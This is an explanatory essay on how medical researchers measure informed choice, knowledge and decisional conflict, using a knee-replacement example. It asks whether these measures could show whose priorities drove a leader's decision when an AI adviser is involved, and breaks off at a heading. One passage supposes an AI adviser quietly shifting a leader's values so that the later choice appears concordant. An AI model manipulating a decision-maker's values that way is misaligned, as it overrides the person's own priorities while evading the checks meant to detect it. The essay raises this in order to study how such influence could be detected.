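# Informed choice and values-choice concordance: how medicine measures whether a decision is the patient's own, and whether the measures could test leaders advised by AI

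## What makes a medical decision good when there is no single right answer

Informed choice and values-choice concordance are two standards medical researchers use to judge whether a decision about health care is the patient's own. An informed choice is based on relevant knowledge, agrees with the person's values and is acted on. Values-choice concordance is narrower and covers only the fit between what a person says is important and the option they choose or receive. Both standards are closely tied to research on patient decision aids, which are booklets, videos or interactive tools that set out the options for a health decision, with their benefits and harms, and help the person work out what matters to them. Researchers needed a way to tell whether these aids work, and for many of the decisions involved they could not simply count cures. The same difficulty arises outside medicine whenever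 someone decides with the help of an adviser, as when a political or business leader consults an AI.

### A decision with two reasonable options

A 68-year-old woman with osteoarthritis in one knee can have the joint replaced or carry on with exercise and medicine. Surgery usually relieves the pain, but it requires months of recovery and carries a small risk of infection, blood clots or worse. Exercise and medicine spare her the operation and leave surgery open for later, but she may go on limping. She can learn the odds of each result from clinical studies, but not how much it is worth to walk the dog without pain or how heavily to weigh her dread of surgery.

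Researchers call a decision like hers preference-sensitive because it has two or more reasonable options and the best one depends on what the person cares about. For such decisions, many clinicians now favor shared decision-making over the older habit of deciding for the patient. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013) defines shared decision-making as a process in which clinicians and patients decide together, using the best available evidence, and the patient thinks through the likely benefits and harms of each option before telling the clinician what she prefers. People can also make an informed choice without a clinician present. For example, people invited to cancer screening often decide at home with a leaflet.

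### What a decision aid contains, and what it leaves out

By 2003 hundreds of decision aids were available or being developed, and patients had no easy way to tell which were reliable. The aids also changed what people chose. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, recall that fewer patients had hysterectomies or operations for herniated discs once they knew about the nonsurgical options. That looked like progress as long as the aids were unbiased, but a biased aid could presumably change patients' choices just as well. In September 2003, researchers and practitioners at a conference in Swansea, Wales, founded the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration to set quality criteria for the aids.

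The Collaboration chooses its criteria by repeated voting. Participants rate each proposed item, see how the whole group rated it, and rate it again. More than 100 people from 14 countries voted on the first, 74-item checklist. Criteria about patients' personal stories fell short of the threshold, largely because voters could not tell whether stories help readers or bias them. For the current edition, 202 participants from 26 countries voted. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) lists seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that are essential for reducing bias, and 54 that are desirable.

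Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, list what a tool must do to qualify as a patient decision aid. It must describe the health condition, state the decision, identify its audience, list the options (including doing nothing, where relevant) and describe their benefits and harms. It must also either prompt patients to think about which of these features matter most to them, or describe what living with the consequences is like. An aid can therefore qualify without an explicit values clarification method, which is an exercise that helps a person work out and state what matters to them in a decision. Such a method appears only among the 54 criteria that are desirable but not required.

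A decision aid does not recommend an option or replace the conversation with a clinician. The essential criteria include balanced, non-directive presentation and a plain statement of who paid for the aid's development. A stricter criterion, that developers take no money from anyone who stands to gain or lose by the patient's choice, is desirable but not essential, although one of the Collaboration's teams argued for a version of it in 2013. Another team asked that year whether aids should ever nudge patients toward certain options. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) leaves open how to support a decision when experts consider one of the options to be of low value, as with prostate screening for certain groups of men.

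These criteria carry some legal weight. Washington State has used them since 2016 to certify decision aids, including aids for joint replacement, and clinicians there who use a certified aid get added legal protection.

### Why the outcome cannot grade the decision

When several options are reasonable, patients' later health does not show whether they decided well. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, a 2013 review for the Collaboration by Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, gives three reasons. Usually, none of the options is clearly better for health. The patient is also deciding under uncertainty, so the decision should be judged by the odds at the time, not by how it turned out. And patients weigh the possible results differently. Some refuse chemotherapy because avoiding severe side effects now matters more to them than a better chance of short-term survival.

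Some invented figures show how this works for the woman with the bad knee. Suppose that, out of 100 patients like her, surgery brings lasting relief to 85 and a serious complication to 3, while exercise and medicine bring relief to 40 and a complication to nobody. Let relief be worth 1 to her and a serious complication −*w*, so that *w* stands for how many times worse the complication would be than the relief would be good. On average, then:

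- surgery is worth 0.85 − 0.03*w*
- exercise and medicine are worth 0.40

Surgery is the better choice whenever *w* is below 15, so a patient whose *w* is 5 should have the operation. If she is one of the unlucky three, she made the same decision as the other 97, on the same facts and for the same reasons, and judging the decision by its result would penalize her for bad luck. Sepucha and colleagues similarly say that an unexpected complication is a reason to improve the procedure but doesn't reflect on the patient's choice to have it.

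A patient whose *w* is 30 should decline the operation, given the same facts. Averaging over thousands of patients removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove the differences in *w*. To conclude that the surgical group did better overall, someone has to choose one weighting of pain against complications for everyone, and patients disagree about what that weighting should be.

Other convenient measures have similar problems. A large American project found that decision aids for hip and knee arthritis reduced operations and costs, but a fall in operations is good only if the patients who skipped surgery knew the facts and did not want it. Some trials have reported only the change in uptake. Anxiety is also a poor measure. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found little evidence linking anxiety to bad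 consequences of decision-making, though 30% of the trials in a major 2017 review still measured it.

Knowing the outcome can also bias the other measurements. A patient with an infected knee may remember feeling rushed into the decision, even if they didn't feel rushed at the time. Glyn Elwyn and Talya Miron-Shatz therefore argued in 2010 that researchers should assess the decision process before and immediately after the patient uses the decision aid. Others reply that people keep reinterpreting a decision long after they make it, so later regret is worth recording too. Both views can be right, as long as researchers don't use regret to judge the original decision.

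Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to grade decisions by outcome has a drawback. Well-informed patients may turn down colon cancer screening, which prolongs life. A health system that pays doctors by their screening rates will count that as a failure, while a decision aid researcher may count it as a success.

### Decision process and decision quality

The Collaboration recommends evidence on the quality of the decision process, which has five attributes, and on decision quality instead of health outcomes. Decision quality is the extent to which a person is informed and receives the option that fits their goals. Sepucha and colleagues reviewed 86 randomized trials of decision aids and counted how often researchers had measured each attribute of the process.

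| | Attribute | Times measured in 86 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Decision process | The patient recognizes that there is a decision to make | 13 |
| | The patient feels informed about the options and their consequences | 55 |
| | The patient feels clear about what matters most | 56 |
| | The patient discusses goals and preferences with the clinician | 8 |
| | The patient takes part in the decision | 33 |
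| Decision quality | The patient is informed | 59 |
| | The option matches what matters most to the patient | 13 |

Feeling informed and being informed fall on opposite sides of this division because a patient can have one without the other. Researchers measure the feeling by asking patients about it, mostly with the Decisional Conflict Scale, a 16-item questionnaire on felt uncertainty. They measure knowledge with factual questions. A man who is sure that a replacement knee lasts forever will do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Concordance takes more work to measure than either, because researchers need the patient's stated values, a record of the option chosen, and a way to calculate how well the two match.

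Perhaps because of that work, few trials measure concordance. Only 13 of the 86 did, and none of the 86 covered every attribute. Trenaman and colleagues examined 49 newer trials, of which 12 measured concordance and 36 measured knowledge. Concordance bears most directly on whose decision it was, yet it is among the attributes with the least data. This is despite the large number of trials in the field. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, the 2024 edition of that review series, covers 209 trials, nine of them on joint replacement.

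In theory, a good process should produce good decisions, because people who deliberate are less prone to the biases of quick judgment and so should end up better informed and closer to their own values. Sepucha and colleagues list it as an open question whether the process measures predict decision quality. Trenaman and colleagues add that real decisions depend on relationships, emotions and practical constraints that the theory tends to leave out. If the woman with arthritis puts off surgery because nobody can look after her husband while she recovers, it is unclear whether her choice departs from her values or expresses them.

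### The definition of informed choice

The three-part definition predates the Collaboration. It goes back to 1989, when the nursing researchers Annette O'Connor and Linda O'Brien-Pallas described an effective decision as one "based on relevant knowledge, consistent with the decision-maker's values and behaviourally implemented". Sprosen and colleagues compared 16 systematic reviews and found later versions of this definition under the names "informed choice", "informed decision" and "decision quality". No two reviews defined the same concept in identical words, and Sprosen and colleagues conclude that the field still has no consensus on what informed choice is or how to measure it.

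Each part of the formula excludes a different kind of failure. A patient who chooses surgery because she believes exercise never helps arthritis fails on knowledge. A patient who understands everything and badly wants to avoid an operation, but gives in to an enthusiastic surgeon, fails on values. The last part, implementation, is the most awkward. A patient may make an informed decision that fits her values but never get the operation because the waiting list is too long. That seems to be a failure of the health service rather than of her decision, and Sepucha and colleagues do not settle whether researchers should measure the option chosen or the option carried out.

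Bekker, Thornton and colleagues (1999) define an informed decision more strictly, as one that a reasonable person reaches by reasoning about the pros and cons of every available option, and that fits what the person believes. The 1989 formula accepts a snap decision if the person happens to know the facts and the choice happens to fit their values. Bekker's definition rules this out, but researchers must then find a way to judge the reasoning.

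Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation*, raise the more basic doubt that informed choice may be an abstract ideal, like justice, rather than an event that either happens or does not. They argue that one could define a just verdict as one in which the jury weighs the necessary evidence and the sentence agrees with society's values, and then score trials as just or unjust, but few people would trust the scores. They would instead treat informed choice as a set of separate outcomes. This is a strong objection to a single yes-or-no score. It is a weaker objection to measuring the parts, because a patient who gets most of the facts wrong, or who picks the option she says she least wants, has a problem however informed choice is defined.

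The 1989 definition also leaves out voluntariness, which standard accounts of informed consent include. Voluntariness means roughly that the person acts without being under someone else's control. The definition requires the choice to agree with the person's values but doesn't address where those values came from. Most of the case for concordance rests on autonomy, which *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* divides into agency, which means being able to choose at all, and authenticity, which means leading a life that one has chosen for oneself. A match between choice and stated values is good evidence of authenticity only if the values were the person's own.

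### From patients to leaders

A leader who relies on an AI adviser often faces the same kind of choice as the woman with the bad knee. A minister deciding whether to close schools during an epidemic has several defensible options and uncertain odds, and must weigh lost schooling against illness with no agreed way to compare them. The outcome of the epidemic will not show whether the decision was sound, let alone whose priorities determined it. The medical measures seem as if they could help, because researchers could test what the minister knows, record what the minister says matters, and compare the decision with that record.

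But unlike a decision aid, an AI adviser doesn't have to withhold its recommendation, and it may influence a person's values as well as the choice. In the arithmetic above, a patient whose *w* is 30 should refuse surgery. If an adviser persuades her to lower it to 5 before anyone records it, she will choose surgery, and her choice will match her stated values perfectly. Could measures designed for patients show whose priorities determined the choice?

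## Testing what the decision-maker knows

Before researchers can test a patient's knowledge, somebody has to decide which facts matter, which answers are right and how many right answers are enough. For people like the woman with the bad knee, a team led by Karen Sepucha at Massachusetts General Hospital developed the Hip/Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument, a questionnaire that takes about five minutes. One part records patients' goals, and the other tests their knowledge.

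### Building the knee test

Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011), in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, drew a list of candidate facts from a review of the clinical evidence and from focus groups with patients. Then 88 patients and 51 clinicians rated the facts. According to Sepucha and Fowler (2013), in *Measuring Decision Quality*, raters could comment on each fact's accuracy and importance and suggest missing facts. Survey specialists then wrote the questions. Ten patients answered a draft while an interviewer watched, and afterwards explained what they thought each question meant.

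The team tested the questionnaire on 382 patients and 45 clinicians. They dropped one of the nine knowledge questions, on the usefulness of imaging, because only 43% of clinicians answered it correctly. This was a judgment call, since a question that most clinicians get wrong may be badly written or may cover something they should know but don't.

In one of the eight remaining questions, patients estimate how many people out of 100 will have a serious complication, such as a life-threatening blood clot, within three months of a joint replacement. They can choose fewer than 5 (the correct answer), 5 to 10, 11 to 15, more than 15, or "not sure". Each question is worth one point, divided equally among its parts if it has several. A wrong answer or "not sure" earns nothing. The score is the points earned divided by the number of questions, so a patient who gets five questions right and half the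 parts of a sixth scores 5.5/8, or 69%.

Some patients took the test again four to six weeks later. Their two scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The team had no better test to check the scores against, so they compared groups that should differ in knowledge. Clinicians averaged 78% and patients 61%. In a separate randomized trial, 127 patients considering a joint replacement received either a standard hospital booklet or the booklet plus a decision aid. About a week later, the decision aid group averaged 68% and the control group 54%.

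Answers to individual questions show more than the averages do. In the control group, 38% were not sure how common serious complications are and 18% picked a wrong number, compared with 15% and 11% in the decision aid group. Most of the difference therefore came from fewer people being unsure. The standard scoring doesn't show this, but the distinction matters because a patient who knows that she doesn't know can at least ask someone before deciding. One prostate screening trial in the review *Web-Based Versus Usual Care and Other Formats of Decision Aids* deducted a point for each wrong answer and gave zero for a blank, which separates not knowing from being wrong.

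### Knowing the odds

Patients may know that something can happen without knowing how likely it is. Researchers call knowing the likelihood accurate risk perception. *Do patient decision aids help people who are facing decisions*, a review of decision aids for organ transplants, defines it as the ability to judge the probability of an outcome for a person with similar characteristics to oneself. In the survey of 382 patients, 85% knew that a new joint can become infected and 87% knew that surgery can cause a blood clot in the leg, but only 43% knew how rare serious complications are.

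A mistake about the odds can reverse a decision. In the invented figures from the previous section, surgery was the better choice whenever *w*, the weight a patient gives to a complication, was below 15. If a patient believes that 15 in 100 patients have a complication, instead of the actual 3, that threshold falls to 3. If her *w* is 5, she will refuse an operation that suits her, and her refusal will fit her values given what she believes.

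Many researchers report accurate risk perception separately for this reason. In one heart disease trial, *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making*, the share of patients who could identify the effective ways to prevent heart disease rose by 28 percentage points after they used the aid, and the share who judged their own risk accurately rose by 33 points. Trials measure risk perception much less often than general knowledge. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest Cochrane review, pooled 107 trials on knowledge and 25 on accuracy of risk perception.

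The knee test combines the two. Three of its eight questions are about odds: how often pain improves, how often the new joint needs replacing and how often serious complications occur. A patient could get all three wrong and still score 63%, which is more than the average patient scored in the survey.

### How much is enough

Researchers need a pass mark to classify a patient as informed, and a common choice is the sample's median score. *Randomized Trial of Information for Older Women*, a trial about stopping breast screening, counted a woman's knowledge as adequate if she scored at or above the median on 11 true/false questions. Under that rule, at least half the sample passes however little anyone knows. Ghanouni and colleagues object that a word like "adequate" implies an absolute standard, which a median cannot provide.

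Requiring a fixed share of correct answers avoids this problem, but researchers disagree about what the share should be. *Development and pilot of a decision-aid for patients with bipolar II disorder* set the pass mark at 50%, and all but one patient passed. When the researchers tried a pass mark of 75% instead, 77% of patients passed. *A targeted decision aid for the elderly*, on colorectal cancer screening, required 10 correct answers to 15 true/false questions. Only 4% of participants passed before using the aid, and 52% passed afterwards. About 15% of people guessing at random would pass. The most extreme example that Ghanouni and colleagues give is a breast screening survey with 13 knowledge questions. The share of women counted as having made an informed choice fell from 88% with a pass mark of 8 to 19% with a pass mark of 13.

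For the knee test, Sepucha and colleagues suggest a pass mark of 68%, the average score among people who had seen the decision aid. Mass General's *Decision Quality*, a guide from the team behind the instrument, says that researchers often set the mark this way. The mark is realistic, but it depends on how much one aid taught people. The table shows roughly how much the choice of mark matters. It uses the published averages and spreads for the knee test and assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

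| Pass mark | Control group | Decision aid group | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% informed | 84% informed | 98% informed |
| 60% | 38% | 67% | 90% |
| 68% | 23% | 50% | 76% |
| 80% | 9% | 25% | 44% |

A larger share of the decision aid group counts as informed at every pass mark, so a trial can show that an aid helped without settling where the mark belongs. But whether most patients count as informed depends on the mark. In the decision aid group, the share who do falls from 84% to 25% as the mark rises. At the suggested mark of 68%, about a quarter of the clinicians would count as uninformed.

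Researchers could instead ask professionals, or people who have lived with the results of the decision, what a patient needs to know. So far, this has helped researchers choose questions more than set a pass mark. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening* used a seven-point Danish test that drew on citizens' information needs and on what health professionals considered adequate. Almost half the respondents scored 6 or 7 before the trial began, which left little room to detect improvement.

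Clinicians and patients also disagree about which facts a test should cover. When Sepucha's team asked both groups to pick the three most important facts about joint replacement, 88% of clinicians but 51% of patients chose the fact that most people have less pain when walking afterwards. Former patients know what recovery is like in a way that no guideline can convey, though usually only for the option they took.

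Ghanouni and colleagues would replace pass marks with results for each question, so that readers can see how people did on the facts they care about. This seems right for judging a decision aid, but it is less helpful to someone who must decide whether a particular person is ready to choose, because that yes-or-no decision needs some kind of cutoff.

### Feeling informed

How informed people feel may not be a reliable guide to what they know, though asking them would be much easier than testing them. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) reports on a survey of 2,575 American adults aged 40 and over who had made one of nine common medical decisions in the previous two years. They rated how informed they felt from 0 to 10 and answered factual questions about their decision. Overall, their knowledge scores were unrelated to whether they felt extremely well informed. People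 who knew more were more likely to feel extremely well informed when the decision was about surgery, and less likely when it was about cancer screening, but neither pattern was statistically significant.

People who trusted their doctor were more likely to feel extremely well informed, whatever the type of decision. The thesis *Developing a measure of informed choice in cancer screening* similarly found that people's attitudes strongly predicted how informed they felt, while their knowledge of the risks and benefits did not. If the same is true of leaders, a minister who trusts an adviser may feel well briefed partly because of that trust.

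One weakness of the American survey is that people may forget facts within two years and still remember having felt informed. A recent trial, *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026), measured both knowledge and feeling informed much closer to the decision. It followed 573 patients at ten American clinics as the clinics switched from usual care to offering an online decision aid. Patients in the decision aid group felt more informed than those in the usual care group (5.6 out of 10 against 4.8), but the difference in their knowledge scores (69.6% against 66.1%) was not statistically significant.

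Only 44% of patients in the decision aid group had looked at the aid, which may explain why they learned so little from it. They still felt more informed, even after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had reviewed any information. The comparison is imperfect because patients rated how informed they felt before seeing the surgeon and took the knowledge test afterwards. Schumacher and colleagues consider the extra confidence useful in itself, since it may help patients speak up in front of a surgeon. If so, the feeling is worth measuring separately, but that doesn't justify using it in place of a knowledge test.

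Feeling informed and making an informed choice are sometimes related. In a Dutch study of pregnancy scans, *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, women who had made an informed choice felt somewhat more informed than those who had not. But the women whose choices the researchers classed as uninformed still felt fairly well informed, with a median score of 25 on a scale from 0 (fully informed) to 100 (not informed at all).

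One experiment shows how the gap can arise. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and only one side's three arguments.

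The people who had read only one side rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did, felt just as competent to decide, and were slightly more confident. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who had read only the case for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. When some of the people who had read one side later read the other, their recommendations moved back to roughly the control group's level. They had been open to the other side's arguments but had not noticed that those arguments were missing.

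### Who chooses the facts

A factual test might have missed this. If the questions had covered only the article each person read, the one-sided readers could have scored 100%. Someone who chooses which facts are tested and also supplies the answers can make a decision-maker score as informed without telling them anything false.

The knee test's correct answers include four that favor surgery: pain usually gets worse without it, more than three-quarters of patients have less pain when walking after it, fewer than 5 in 100 have a serious complication, and most replacement joints last at least 15 years. An enthusiastic surgeon could teach a patient just these four facts, test her on them and record a perfect score. She might still not know that exercise and physical therapy can relieve the pain, or that recovery usually takes three to nine months.

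The choice of questions can also change the score without favoring either option. The 382 patients in the survey averaged 86% on four of the test's easier questions and 35% on four of the harder ones.

The people who write the test often have ties to the people who provide the information. The prostate screening trials mentioned above based their questions on the content of the decision aids. A 2013 review by Sepucha and colleagues found that researchers had created 36 of 59 knowledge tests specifically for the study that used them. Four of the people who wrote the knee test received salary or research support from the foundation that co-produced the decision aid in their trial. This doesn't mean that the questions were slanted, but a high score on such a test partly shows that people remember what they were taught.

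The same thing happens with policy decisions. *A Community Jury on initiating weight management conversations in primary care* describes a panel of citizens who advised on whether family doctors should raise the subject of weight. The researchers tested the panel with ten questions and required 50% correct answers. They wrote the questions from the experts' presentations, so the test would have missed anything the experts left out.

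The usual reply is to have someone with no stake in the choice review the evidence and write the questions, which the adviser never sees. This would work well against one-sided information like that in the school experiment, because people who had read only the case for merging would fail the questions about staying separate. It helps less with options that nobody has listed.

Standards for balance also help, because they give the writer something definite to check. For example, an aid must let readers compare the good and bad features of every option, and it must state risks for the same number of people over the same period. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* scored aids on these points from 1 to 4, and on using the same number of people, some aids scored 1 and others 4. General impressions are less reliable. In *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient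 decision aids*, 87% of 263 doctors thought the information on choices was balanced, but only 59% thought the aids were free of vested interests.

Independence doesn't make the question writer neutral, however. Sepucha and Fowler sort the necessary facts into five areas (the disease, the choices, their benefits, their harms and the decision situation, such as its urgency) but don't say how many facts to test from each. Ghanouni and colleagues point out that experts' values shape even the guidelines. Some experts think everyone invited to cancer screening must know that it can find cancers that would never have caused trouble, while others think this frightens people needlessly. Publishing the questions and the reasons for choosing them at least lets others object.

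An independent test writer also needs an independent source of facts. For knee surgery, the writer can consult clinical trials and thousands of former patients. For a minister deciding about schools in the first weeks of an epidemic, there may be neither. If the minister's AI adviser has done most of the analysis, the test writer may have to get the correct answers from the same AI.

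## Measuring how conflicted the decision-maker feels

A patient can pass a knowledge test and still feel unable to choose. In the 1970s the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann called this state decisional conflict, meaning that a person wants both to accept and to decline the same option. Nurses added it to a standard list of diagnoses in 1988. Typical signs are wavering between options, putting off the decision and worrying aloud about what could go wrong.

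Annette O'Connor, who co-wrote the 1989 definition of an effective decision, built the Decisional Conflict Scale because researchers lacked a way to evaluate decision aids and identify what help a particular patient needed. She tested it on 909 people deciding about a flu vaccine or breast cancer screening (*Validation of a decisional conflict scale*, 1995). The scale distinguished people with firm intentions from people who were unsure, and among participants who completed it again two weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. Trenaman and colleagues later found that 72 of 135 decision aid trials used the scale.

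### Sixteen statements

The patient first ticks the option she prefers, or "unsure". This answer doesn't count toward the score. She then rates 16 statements from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The statements form five groups, or subscales, each with its own score. The table gives a sample statement from each group, as worded in O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993). The answers are invented for the woman with the bad knee, who is leaning toward surgery.

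| Subscale | Sample statement | Her answers | Subscale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | I know the benefits of each option | 0, 1, 1 | 16.7 |
| Values clarity | I am clear about which benefits matter most to me | 1, 1, 2 | 33.3 |
| Support | I am choosing without pressure from others | 0, 0, 1 | 8.3 |
| Uncertainty | I feel sure about what to choose | 2, 3, 3 | 66.7 |
| Effective decision | I expect to stick with my decision | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 31.3 |

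The total score is the average answer multiplied by 25, so that it runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict):

score = (sum of the 16 answers ÷ 16) × 25

Her answers add up to 20, which gives 20 ÷ 16 × 25 = 31.25. The subscales show that she feels informed and supported but can't settle on an option. Another patient might strongly disagree with five statements, including all three about being informed, and strongly agree with the other eleven. This second patient would also score 31.25 but would need different help.

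Patients who have not yet decided usually skip the four statements on effective decision, and researchers then average the other twelve. A ten-question version for people who find reading difficult has only "yes", "unsure" and "no" as answers.

### What the cut-offs rest on

According to O'Connor, scores below 25 are associated with acting on a decision, and scores above 37.5 with delaying the decision or feeling unsure about carrying it out. Someone who answers "agree" to every statement scores exactly 25. The woman with the bad knee scores between these two thresholds.

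*Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* (Pozzar, Berry and Hong, 2019) attributes the cut-offs to a 1998 trial of a decision aid for women considering hormone therapy after menopause. The lower cut-off has since gained broader support from *Decisional Conflict Scale Findings among Patients and Surrogates Making Health Decisions* (Garvelink, Boland and Klein, 2019), a review of 253 studies that also found scores below 25 were associated with carrying out decisions.

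This pattern across groups is a much weaker guide to what one patient will do. O'Connor reports that people who delay a decision score 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than people who make one. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen delayer will have a higher score than a randomly chosen decider 61% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some researchers nevertheless use the cut-offs as if they recorded what patients did. Rego, Gonçalves and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of spirituality on decision-making in palliative care outpatients*, counted 56 of 95 patients as having been able to implement their decision because they scored below 25.

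It is also unclear whether low conflict helps people decide or deciding makes them feel less conflicted. To find out, researchers need to know when each patient answered. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (Garvelink, Boland and Klein, 2019) reviewed 394 articles and found that most studies did not report when in the decision they had measured conflict. The companion review of scores found that timing matters. Patients without decision support tended to become more conflicted shortly after deciding, with scores above 37.4. Patients who had used decision support became less conflicted at first, but more than six months later their scores had levelled off or risen.

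The most striking predictions come from an unpublished 2005 master's thesis that O'Connor cites. For each additional unit of conflict, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay, five times more likely to express regret and three times more likely to fail a knowledge test. O'Connor doesn't define the unit, but it is presumably a full step on the answer scale, or 25 points out of 100, because a 59-fold increase per point would be absurd. Even so, readers would need to see the underlying counts before relying on a ratio that large.

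### A four-question version and a scale for regret

Clinicians rarely have time for 16 statements, so O'Connor and France Légaré wrote a four-question version, the SURE test. Patients answer yes or no to whether they feel sure about the best choice, know the benefits and risks of each option, are clear about which of these matter most to them, and have enough support and advice. Each yes counts as one point, and a score below 4 suggests conflict.

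*Screening for decisional conflict in clinical practice* compares the short test with the full scale in 654 patients. About 34 of them had significant conflict according to the full scale, and the short test flagged 32 of these. It also flagged about 63 of the other 620, so only about a third of the people it flagged had significant conflict on the full scale. That is acceptable if being flagged leads only to a conversation with a nurse. But the same people answered similar questions on both tests, so comparing the results can't show whether either test identifies bad decisions.

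O'Connor also gives results for 1,474 patients whose clinics had referred them to video decision aids. Of those who answered yes to all four questions, 96% had chosen a treatment, compared with about 63% of those who answered no at least once. Additional "no" answers made little difference. Of the patients who answered yes to three questions, 66% had chosen, as had 65% of the few who answered yes to none. Many people evidently choose while they still feel conflicted.

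Patients complete the Decision Regret Scale after making a decision. They rate five statements, including that the decision was right and that they would make the same choice again, and researchers convert the answers to a score from 0 to 100. *Suboptimal quality of female oncofertility care*, a study of cancer survivors' decisions about preserving fertility, counted 0 as no regret, 1 to 25 as mild regret, and anything higher as moderate to severe regret.

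*Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* distinguishes between regret that comes from blaming oneself for deciding badly and regret that comes from knowing another option would have turned out better. Only self-blame has much to do with how the person decided, so a high regret score may simply reflect a bad outcome. In *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022) found that regret was hard to assess in a breast cancer study and that asking about it affected the patient.

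Conflict seems to precede regret in some settings. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) followed patients from 17 Canadian clinics and found more regret two weeks later among those who had felt conflicted in the consultation. Studies that measure both at once are less convincing. In *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors*, cancer patients filled in both scales after doctors had placed a device in a vein for their treatment, and the researchers warn that the scales may partly measure the same thing. A patient who disagrees with "I am satisfied with my decision" on the conflict scale is already close to expressing regret.

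### Three reasons for feeling calm

Three patients with bad knees could all choose surgery and all score 12.5. One has compared the options carefully and found that surgery suits her. Another has told the surgeon to decide and is relieved not to have to. The third badly wanted to avoid an operation until an enthusiastic surgeon talked her into one. All three can honestly agree that they feel sure, have enough advice and are satisfied, so the score does not distinguish between them.

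A low score also doesn't show that a patient understands the decision. Among O'Connor's original 909 people, conflict and knowledge correlated at only −0.16, so knowledge accounted for less than 3% of the variation in conflict. Those decisions were fairly easy, but a study of a harder one found something similar. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) covered 56 German patients who were about to start treatment. Interviewers gave each patient one score for understanding their situation and another for reasoning about it. Neither score was significantly related to decisional conflict, although with only 45 completed conflict scales the study could have missed a modest link. Conflict rose with anxiety (a correlation of 0.56) and depression (0.51).

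Hardly any of these patients mentioned that they could have treatment for their symptoms alone. Yet they averaged 34 on the informed subscale, closer to "agree" than to "neither agree nor disagree", and one of its three statements is about knowing the available options. In a similar finding about mood, Rego and colleagues reported that patients with a stronger sense of meaning and peace felt less conflicted. Peace of mind is good for a dying patient, but it doesn't show how the patient chose.

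The scale depends heavily on people's own impression of what they know, and the surveys in the previous section showed that people who feel informed often aren't. Pozzar and colleagues analyzed the answers of 473 men with early prostate cancer and found that the two statements that best revealed how conflicted a man was were about knowing the benefits and knowing the risks of each option.

Careful thought can also raise the score. Suppose a patient is sure about surgery because she thinks it has no risks, and then reads about blood clots. If her answers to the three uncertainty statements each move from "strongly agree" to "neither agree nor disagree", her total rises by 6 ÷ 16 × 25, or about 9 points, although she is now better placed to decide. Janis and Mann themselves thought people make mistakes because they want quick relief from the stress of a hard decision. On their theory, a sudden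 drop in conflict may mean that someone has stopped thinking too early.

### Whether to aim for less conflict

Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, argue that reducing decisional conflict is an untenable goal and that developers of decision aids should drop it. A choice between living with a painful knee and having a risky operation is hard because both options have drawbacks, and a patient who feels torn may simply understand this. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* likewise cites the view that conflict can promote proper deliberation. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* reports an experiment with a lung cancer decision aid in which a values clarification exercise improved the fit between values and choices without reducing conflict.

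In the scale's defence, it was always meant to guide support for patients as well as to give a grade. O'Connor accepts that some decisions are inherently difficult and separates this difficulty from causes that someone can address: feeling uninformed, unclear about one's values, unsupported or pressured. The *Ottawa Decision Support Framework (ODSF) Decisional Needs Coding Manual* (Hoefel, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) defines a decisional need as a deficit that can harm the quality of a decision and requires tailored support. If the woman with the bad knee scores as unclear about her values, the nurse should help her work out what she cares about. If she scores as unsupported or pressured, the nurse might ask what her family has been telling her. The nurse can do both without judging whether surgery is the right choice.

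In *Exploring the Mediating Role of Decisional Conflict*, Stuit, Engelsbel and colleagues (2025) treat the scale's informed, values clarity and support subscales as descriptions of the process, and keep the name decisional conflict for the other two. A study that reports the two groups separately can at least show whether patients became less uncertain because they felt better informed.

This reply is a persuasive defense of using the scale in a clinic, but it doesn't cover how most researchers use it. In the 20-year review, 59% of studies used the scale to evaluate decision support, usually assuming that a lower score is better. O'Connor's scoring instructions encourage this assumption by labeling the ends of the effective decision subscale "good decision" and "bad decision", although its four statements record only how the patient feels about the decision. Trenaman and colleagues point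 out that validity belongs to a particular use and interpretation of the data, not to the questionnaire itself. The evidence supports reading a high score as a sign that someone may need help, but it gives little support to reading a low score as a sign that they have chosen well.

### Confident advice and the pressure statement

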